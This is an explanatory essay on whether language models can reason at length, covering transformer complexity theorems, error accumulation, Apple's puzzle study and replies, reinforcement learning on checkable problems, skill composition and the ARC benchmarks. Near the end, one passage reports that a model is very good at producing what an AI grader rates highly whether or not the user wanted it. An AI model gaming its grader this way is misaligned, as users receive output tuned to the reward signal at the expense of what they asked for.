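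Earlier researchers had proved that transformers answering immediately, without a chain of thought, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems a circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, by doing many simple counts and comparisons in each round. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much chains of thought of different lengths add to what transformers can solve.

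| Written steps for an input of *n* tokens | What a transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably don't include following every list of swaps |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best; probably not whether a route exists between two points on any map of one-way streets |
| In proportion to *n* | Anything that only requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible situations, including the order of the cups |
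| In proportion to *n*² | Whether a route exists on the map |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of *n* |

"Probably" stands for assumptions that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. The results about what transformers can compute also rely on idealised attention and a slightly unusual design. They show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find them. Later work broadly agrees with these results. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can compute anything that any computer can. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related theorem, which shows that written steps can replace extra layers on problems that have to be solved in sequence.

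In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, a limit on how well a single transformer layer can combine two facts from the prompt, such as who John's mother is and what she does for a living. In the proof, Grace knows everybody's mother, Faye knows everybody's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only needs to send the name of John's mother, Helen. Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier needs, so she has to send the whole list. If her message is too short for that, Xavier will sometimes be wrong.

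An attention layer is in Xavier's position, because it collects a summary of limited size from each part of the prompt in one round. It must make mistakes on some questions if

*n* log₂ *n* > *H*(*d* + 1)*p*

- *n* is the number of people in each list.
- *H* is the number of attention operations that the layer runs in parallel.
- *d* is how many numbers each operation produces.
- *p* is the precision of the calculation in bits.

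With 96 operations, 128 numbers each and 16 bits of precision, the limit is about 14,400 people. But real models have dozens of layers, and a second layer could in principle use "Helen" to look up the profession. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to deeper networks with longer chains of facts. Peng and colleagues accept that a short chain of thought can plausibly solve the two-fact version, but they prove that a single layer must write far more tokens when it has to combine many facts in a row.

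These theorems are therefore mainly about answering immediately, which reasoning models don't have to do. None of them implies that a model that writes out its steps must fail after a particular number.

### Long multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the models of the time on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. They drew each calculation as a computation graph, in which every intermediate result is a point and arrows connect it to the results that depend on it. For 7 × 49, multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and the carry is 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the carry makes 34, so the answer is 343. The length of the longest path through the graph is the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

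GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the largest problems, up to five digits by five. Dziri and colleagues then gave GPT-3 extra training on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but still failed on larger ones. It also failed on larger ones when they trained it on the full written working, and when they trained it for much longer at a cost of $90,000.

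The researchers concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of calculations from their training data. A test answer was more likely to be correct if parts of its calculation had appeared in that data. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. A model that was following the method would seldom get the right answer after making a mistake.

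The theorems about single passes can't explain these failures. Dziri and colleagues note that a transformer with perfect weights could do all three of their tasks, so the failures came from the weights that training produced. The models are also more than three years old. A current assistant can multiply large numbers by running code, which solves the practical problem but doesn't show what the network can do by itself.

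*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports newer tests on the list problem, which asks for the largest possible sum without choosing two neighbouring numbers. In these tests, the prompt included a detailed method for solving the problem. Accuracy still fell as the lists grew, but it followed the curve the researchers expected from an accumulation of small random errors. This looks more like errors in carrying out the method than a lack of knowledge of it.

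### Do errors have to accumulate?

LeCun argues that accuracy must decline as chains of reasoning get longer, because errors accumulate. His argument applies the calculation for 20-step problems to chains of any length. If a model makes an error with probability *e* at each step and never recovers, it gets an *n*-step answer right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *e* = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. With a tenth of that error rate, the figures are 90% and 37%, so reducing the error rate delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

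Nothing in this calculation is specific to neural networks. It applies equally to a person doing long division, who copes by checking the work. Dziri and colleagues' version of the argument allows for recovery. Let *s*ₙ be the probability that the work is correct after *n* steps, and let *c* be the probability of getting back on track at any step after going wrong. Then

*s*ₙ = (1 − *e*)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*(1 − *s*ₙ₋₁)

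The first term covers correct work that stays correct, and the second covers wrong work that gets repaired. In a long chain, *s*ₙ settles at *c*/(*c* + *e*) instead of falling to zero. The table uses an error rate of 0.01.

| Chance of repair at each step (*c*) | Correct after 100 steps | Correct after 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% |
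| 0.5 | 98% | 98% |

Dziri and colleagues assumed *c* was tiny because they considered only lucky accidents, in which a wrong intermediate result happens to lead to the right answer. A model that rereads its working and finds the mistake could have a much higher *c*. So the dispute is about how often models find their mistakes this way, and whether they do it before giving an answer.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), though better known for supporting the critics, provides some evidence that models can repair their mistakes. It examined the chains of thought that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote while solving puzzles. On moderately hard puzzles, the model typically tried wrong solutions before arriving at correct ones. On the hardest, it often stuck with an early wrong solution until it ran out of tokens. This suggests that *c* is well above zero on some problems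 but drops on harder ones, where the model most needs to correct itself. An outside check can help a great deal. A model working with Lean, for example, doesn't have to notice every mistake by itself.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee and her colleagues at Apple used puzzles because they could make them longer without changing the rules and check every move with a program.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where reasoning models mostly failed |
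| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers change places along a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
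| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks, moving only the top ones | Roughly in proportion to *n* | By 30 blocks |

They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

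On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, every model scored close to zero. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most were still well under their token limits. This drop was clearest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

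Part of the collapse occurs because longer solutions leave more chances for error. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. If the error rate per move stays the same, this roughly squares the probability of getting every move right. A model that solves the seven-disk puzzle half the time would then solve about 25% of eight-disk puzzles, 6% of nine-disk puzzles and less than 0.4% of ten-disk puzzles. On a chart, that looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is as good at each move as before.

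But this can't be the whole explanation. In River Crossing, the models failed on a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve and could go wrong as early as the fourth, while in the Tower of Hanoi they sometimes made 100 correct moves in a row. The individual steps in River Crossing must be much harder for them. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web. McCoy's group likewise attributed GPT-4's trouble with uncommon ciphers to their rarity.

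### The replies to Apple

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with the help of Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The models had therefore scored zero for failing to do something impossible. Apple's revised paper leaves those sizes out. The correction doesn't explain all the failures, because the models had mostly failed with three pairs, when the puzzle can be solved.

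Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13, and Apple has since dropped the larger sizes. But listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early by choice, and cites one that ended its list "to avoid making this too long". This might explain some of the drop in effort near the collapse, but not the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that ten-disk solutions typically went wrong within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

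Next, he asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that well-known programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one is a poor test of reasoning. That is fair, but a model that can write the program has a method for any number of disks, so lack of a method doesn't explain why it fails to list 1,023 moves correctly.

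Apple's best answer is an experiment in which the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. Performance on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping hardly improved, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out steps they had been given. The evidence is good for the Tower of Hanoi but much weaker for Checker Jumping, because the method supplied there was a search that tries each possible move and goes back if it leads nowhere. Carrying out this search can take far more steps than the 24 moves in the solution, so the models still had to do most of the hard work.

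Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether choosing tokens at random caused the collapse, by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. It then collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than with the usual random choice, so randomness wasn't the main cause. But a model that always picks the most probable token can still get one move in a hundred wrong, so the experiment doesn't rule out accumulating errors.

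### Puzzle results from 2026

*A model of errors in transformers* includes a more controlled version of the Tower of Hanoi test, which kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied only how many of the first moves a model had to list. The researchers also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as the list grew, again along the curve expected from small random errors. Other causes could produce a similar curve, but this is the best evidence that the Tower of Hanoi collapse comes from the number of moves rather than a new difficulty in larger puzzles.

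Newer models also solve harder puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved most of the puzzles reliably up to level five or six, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study, typically broke down between levels one and three on puzzles with many constraints or steps. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are now about a year old, so current models may do better.

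Defenders of scaling would predict this, and it counts against reading Apple's results as evidence of a fixed barrier. But the better models still collapsed eventually. Models again got furthest with the Tower of Hanoi and broke down earlier on Checker Jumping. They also broke down early on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours. These two puzzles are better evidence for the critics than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can fail on them without writing hundreds of moves.

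Tools make a large difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on circuit problems, with and without the ability to run code. When the models could not run code, their performance collapsed on problems that needed many steps, even though every request ran to completion. Running code kept their success rate per step much more stable, though, as with other hybrids, this result depends on both the network and its tools.

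### Separating length from difficulty

A test should distinguish a model that can't do the individual steps from one that loses accuracy because there are so many of them. *LEAD* (2026) describes a useful design in which the prompt explains the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model has to give both the next move and the resulting position. Researchers can see whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the pieces. They also compare a single long response with a procedure in which the model sees only the current position and makes one move at a time.

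A variation would be to start the model at random points in the ten-disk solution and ask it for the next 20 moves. Suppose it gets 99.9% of these short stretches right. The full solution contains about 51 of them, so if errors merely accumulate, the model should get about 95% of full solutions right. If it gets only 40%, something about long responses is causing extra mistakes, such as losing track of earlier moves or stopping early. Developers could try to fix that by training on longer tasks or restarting the model from the current position.

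The critics would have a stronger case if a model kept failing on the short stretches even when given the strategy and plenty of room to reason. They could also test models on newly invented puzzles that take about a dozen moves to solve. Output limits would not affect solutions that short, so length could not explain repeated failures.

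## Whether training on checkable problems adds reasoning ability

Reasoning models get further through long problems than the models they were made from, mainly because of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some researchers think this training teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. Others think it mostly makes models reliably solve problems they could already solve occasionally.

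In each round of this training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and those that score above the group's average become more probable. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also scales how strongly each attempt is reinforced or discouraged. An attempt's advantage is (*r* − *m*)/*σ*, where *r* is its reward of 1 or 0, *m* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. The checking program tests only the final result, but when that result is correct, training reinforces everything the model wrote to reach it, including any bad reasoning.

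### One attempt or hundreds

The best-known evidence that this training adds little comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

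The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

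An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 54% | 93% |
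| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training made the model much better at problem A, but it lost the rare approach that worked on B. The base model's catching up is not very informative, because any model with some chance of solving a problem will solve it eventually. Its overtaking the trained model matters more, since that means training made some problems harder to solve. (The loss need not be total. If the trained model's chance on B were 0.1% instead of zero, it would still have a 63% chance of solving it within 1,000 attempts.)

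Yue and colleagues suspected that trained models lose the ability to solve some problems because their answers become too alike. Making the trained model choose tokens more randomly helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large *k*. They also found that a base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

For most users, the improvement at one attempt matters most, because they can't pick out the one correct answer among a hundred. But where a program can find the correct one, as with code or a proof in Lean, making many attempts is a practical way to solve hard problems.

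### Lucky guesses

Answers on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. This means 1,024 random guesses at a question have a 64% chance of including the right answer, and pass@k would then count the question as solved. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave credit only when both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

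It showed no such improvement on Minerva, and little on two easier sets that the base model could already solve in a few attempts. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so another language model judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. But the judge was trained on a reasoning model's output, so it may have rated solutions in that style more favourably.

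Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it could solve. They found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems. On the AIME, they found such a solution for five of the six problems they could judge. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that most correct answers checked by hand rested on valid reasoning.

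Guessing also can't easily explain why the base models overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where an answer must pass a whole set of tests. However, Wen and colleagues cite a study by Yang Chen and others in which a trained model kept its lead on newer programming problems. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the base models' advantage in mathematics, but the crossover seems real for at least some models and training methods.

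### Problems that give the model nothing to learn from

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 85% of the time. At 0.1%, they will all be wrong more than 99% of the time. The model learns nothing from such groups, so it can't learn from problems beyond its ability.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with a small amount of outside help. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just past the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, and trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore extend the limit, but this doesn't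 show that reinforcement learning can do so unaided. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions expanded what a model could solve.

Another reply is that the experiments stopped too early. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that further gains were hard to achieve after several hundred training steps, and left open whether a much longer run would help. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and others trained for longer and saw new patterns of reasoning. According to Wen and colleagues, however, Liu's group also acknowledged a loss on the pass@k measure.

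Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that short and long training affected a model with 1.5 billion parameters differently. Short training raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be in the required format, but raised it much less when format didn't count. The researchers matched the larger gain without training by strengthening a few formatting-related patterns inside the base model. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which looks like a modest improvement in reasoning.

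They also took 29 school-level problems that a similar model got right only after training. The untrained version solved every one within 64 attempts. This strongly supports Yue's view, but only for small models and easy problems.

Training may also stall because the problems run out. Once a model can solve everything in a fixed set, apart from the problems it always fails, there is nothing left to learn from. In *Frontier Learning*, published in September 2026, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed set with a program that generates new problems during training. The program has adjustable settings, such as the number of dice in a probability question and how many faces they have. For each problem, the researchers calculated

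regret = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed), if at least one attempt succeeds, and 0 otherwise

One success in eight attempts gives a regret of 0.875, while eight successes or none give zero. Training concentrated on the settings with the highest regret and often altered one of them slightly, which tended to produce somewhat harder problems as the model improved.

After 500 training steps on the dice questions, a four-billion-parameter model reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for the best other method. On the hardest category, it scored 20.7%, while the standard alternatives stayed below 5.5%. Without the small alterations, overall accuracy was 33.5%, so most of the improvement came from moving gradually to new problems. Gains on other tasks were smaller, for example 34.7% against 31.0% on decimal arithmetic after 200 steps.

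This is good evidence that a plateau on a fixed set of problems does not reflect a limit of reinforcement learning itself. But Faro and colleagues didn't test whether the base model could solve the hardest dice questions given hundreds of attempts. They also trained and tested on the same kind of task.

### Practising parts and practising combinations

In another paper from September 2026, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues tested whether a model that practises skills separately can then combine them. The tasks were operations on lists and other data structures. One copy of a four-billion-parameter model practised single operations, such as inserting 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. Another copy practised sequences, such as making that insertion, deleting the first item and then inserting 5 in second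 place, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both trained for the same number of steps and were rewarded only for the correct final result.

Training on single operations hardly improved the model's performance on sequences, especially those that mixed insertions and deletions. A copy trained on sequences got better at them and was about as good at single operations as the copy trained only on single operations. The gap between the two copies was largest on tasks that required working out several branches and then merging them. Both could do the individual steps almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the copy trained only on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero on the full tasks.

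He and colleagues attribute part of this to accumulating errors. Sequences also create situations that rarely occur in single-step practice, and the error rate may be much higher in those situations. Pruthi's small transformers had a similar weakness when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions.

Other experiments suggest that a model needs some initial ability to combine steps:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.
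- *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if the model had earlier studied examples with two parts. If it hadn't, the training had no effect, even though the model knew the individual skills.
- In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for training without such combinations.
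- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the model must reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. Training carried over to more numbers and to new forms of expression, but the model stayed weak on expressions with most of the work in the right-hand part, such as 8 − (6 ÷ (5 − 2)).

Not every result fits this pattern. *Select and Improve* notes a conflict with work by Lifan Yuan and others, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. But the pattern would be expected from how the training loop works, because training can't reinforce a successful combination of skills that the model never produces.

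### When more reliable steps produce new solutions

The two views can both be right. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time. It will solve about one such problem in a million, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will solve 36% of them. One side can say that training only made existing steps more frequent, and the other that the model now solves problems it effectively couldn't solve before. The second description matters more to anyone who needs the solutions.

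A decisive experiment would use problems that a model can't solve by guessing, such as proofs in Lean. Researchers would select problems that a base model fails in all of 100,000 attempts, so its success rate on each is very probably below 3 in 100,000. They would then train the model on other problems, without a teacher, and give it one attempt at each selected problem. If it solved 30%, training would have raised its success rate about ten-thousandfold or more, and it would be odd to call that only an improvement in reliability. If it solved almost none, but improved on problems the base model sometimes got right, Yue and colleagues would be right about that training method.

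### Research mathematics

Most of these experiments used fairly small models, and the leading models now solve mathematics problems that few people would have expected a base model to solve in any number of attempts. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Epoch's corrected set of 43, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The corrections can explain only part of such a large rise.

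Solving problems with known answers is different from proving new theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many come with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without them. Not all 722 manuscripts can therefore be counted as verified theorems. Even when there is a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

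OpenAI has also said that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, an opinion column in The Korea Times by Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management, repeats the company's claim that this took 88 hours but reports no independent check. The claim is therefore weaker evidence than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean organisations certified.

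These results show how much the whole systems have improved, but not how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Companies also changed the pre-training, the thinking time and the tools, and they rarely release their base models for comparison. Even new theorems don't refute the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes models succeed more often at problems they could already occasionally solve. A model that finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts can still prove a new theorem if a proof checker such as Lean rejects the other 9,999.

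### Writing, judgement and what users want

Karpathy's account of checkability predicts success in mathematics, so that success provides little evidence about tasks without an answer key. Mukunda makes a similar argument in a column, citing writing and curing cancer as tasks where feedback is slow or unclear.

The response to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, seems to support his view. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected reports from users in his newsletter, thezvi, and concluded that the model had "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". Several people said it had made progress on mathematics that other models had failed at. But Mowshowitz thought it was bad at working out what users wanted, and the media company Every called it a step back for writing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to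 work with.

These are conflicting impressions from people who chose their own tasks. One user found Astra's judgement worse than the leading Claude models' but its writing much clearer. The impressions cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the weaknesses, because Astra differs from its rivals in many other ways.

The few measurements are mixed too. Mowshowitz quotes a SemiAnalysis result in which Astra scored 37.6% on what the research firm calls alignment, four times the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks, which seems like good judgement. Astra also scored highest on TasteVal, a test of "research taste", but Mowshowitz suspects that it mostly measures experimental design, and Gwern Branwen has pointed out serious problems with the test.

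More controlled experiments found limited transfer even to tasks with checkable answers. Wen and colleagues' model didn't improve on Minerva, which has many physics problems and allows freer answers. They think this is because the model had been trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on sequences of operations brought only modest gains on tasks that needed new skills, including a clinic-scheduling task described in ordinary language.

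Developers can extend the training loop to writing by having another language model grade the answers, but the model being trained then learns to produce whatever earns high grades. Mowshowitz complains that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

A company could directly measure whether training on checkable problems improves reasoning on other tasks. It would train two copies of the same base model, one with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and the other with the same amount of computation on further text prediction. Both copies would then get the same brief training in following instructions. People who didn't know which copy was which would compare their essays, advice and handling of vague requests. If the first copy did clearly better on these tasks as well as in mathematics, its reasoning ability would have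 transferred to them. If it did better only in mathematics and code, developers would need other training for the rest, and adding more checkable problems would make models more uneven.

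## Learning unfamiliar tasks

Reinforcement learning improves a model most on the kinds of problem it practises, and no company can build practice problems for every task its customers will think of. People can handle unfamiliar tasks because they learn quickly. Someone who has never seen a particular card game can usually play it, though not well, after watching a few hands. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers should measure this ability to learn, and that most tests of AI did not.

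### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as distinct from its skill at any particular task. He argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task by programming in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on about 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

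In simplified form, his definition is

intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of *G*/(*P* + *E*)

- *G* is how far the task goes beyond what the system already knew or practised.
- *P* is the relevant knowledge that the system started with.
- *E* is the relevant information that it gained from practice.

(The full version also requires the system to reach a set level of skill on each task. It measures the three quantities by the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate exactly for a real model.)

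Training on more examples increases a model's experience (*E*) as well as its skill, so the model can get better at every task without becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense. This is why he held that scale alone improves skill but not intelligence.

A defender of scaling can object that training on text has itself made models quicker learners, since a chatbot can pick up a simple invented task from a few examples in the prompt. Whether this learning is efficient depends on what counts as experience. No current model looks efficient if the trillions of tokens of pre-training are included, but some look very efficient if only the examples in the prompt count. A similar problem arises in measuring how efficiently people learn, because nobody knows how much of an adult's childhood to count.

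Chollet designed ARC to compare people and models more fairly. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone acquires early in life, such as how to count to five and that objects don't vanish when covered. Both people and models get the same few examples.

### A puzzle and a game

Here is a made-up puzzle in the style of the first ARC test, shrunk to a single row of five squares.

| | Input | Output |
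| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | red, black, black, grey, black | red, red, red, grey, black |
| Example 2 | black, blue, black, black, grey | black, blue, blue, blue, grey |
| Example 3 | black, black, yellow, black, grey | black, black, yellow, yellow, grey |
| Test | green, black, grey, black, black | ? |

A rule that fits the examples is that the colour spreads to the right until it reaches the grey square, which makes the answer green, green, grey, black, black. The first two examples also fit a rule that the coloured strip always grows to three squares, but the third rules this out because the yellow strip stops at two. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours, and the solver has to get every square right. In version 2 of the test, puzzles often combine several rules.

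Version 3 consists of games without instructions. In ls20, one of the public games, the player steers a block around a maze. A small pattern in the corner of the screen acts as a key, and another pattern marks a locked door. Moving over certain squares changes the key, and the door opens only when the two patterns match. The player also has a limited number of moves. The player has to work all of this out, including what counts as winning, by trying the controls and seeing what changes.

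The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring rule at launch. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had ten people play each game for the first time and took the second-best as the human baseline. For each level that a model completes,

score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human baseline is 20 actions, the scores work out as follows.

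| Actions the model takes | Score for the level |
| --- | --- |
| 20 or fewer | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |

Later levels count for more, and thinking doesn't count as an action. Much like Chollet's definition, the scoring rule gives less credit to a model that needs more experience, so a model that tries everything until something works gets very little. But a model can complete a game and still score 4%, so a low score doesn't always mean that it never understood the game's rules.

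### Seven years of grid puzzles

Scores on version 1 rose slowly at first. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, the winner of a 2020 contest solved 20% of the private puzzles. By early 2024 the best score was only about 34%, although the largest language models had by then grown more than 10,000-fold. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 55.5%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-Pub within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, which roughly halved its errors. Two people who had tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. By late 2026, several models had scored 98.5%.

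This history partly supports both sides. Enlarging models that only predicted text brought little progress, as Chollet expected. Training models to reason and letting them use more computation on each task brought a great deal, and defenders of scaling count these changes as scaling too.

ARC Prize released version 2 of its ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark in March 2025. It said the puzzles exposed gaps that "scaling up" alone does not close, and reported that language models without reasoning training scored 0%. The gaps closed within about a year and a half of the release.

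| Date | System | Score on version 2 | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 with software from the company Poetiq | 75% (public puzzles) | Under $8 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | |

Spending more did not reliably raise scores in June 2025. OpenAI's o3-pro cost $7.55 per puzzle and scored 4.9%, while a version of o3 costing $0.83 scored 6.5%. The June figures come from ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, the contest score from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the 2026 scores from ARC Prize's results page.

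Poetiq's software has a model write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) gives the average human score on version 2 as 60%, which this system had already passed. The common statement that people solve 100% of the puzzles is consistent with that average, because it means that at least two people solved each puzzle, and hardly anyone solves them all.

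### Five months of games

When ARC Prize launched version 3 of its benchmark in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human baseline, and a model that completed every level within that limit would have scored at least 4%. So these models were failing to complete most levels.

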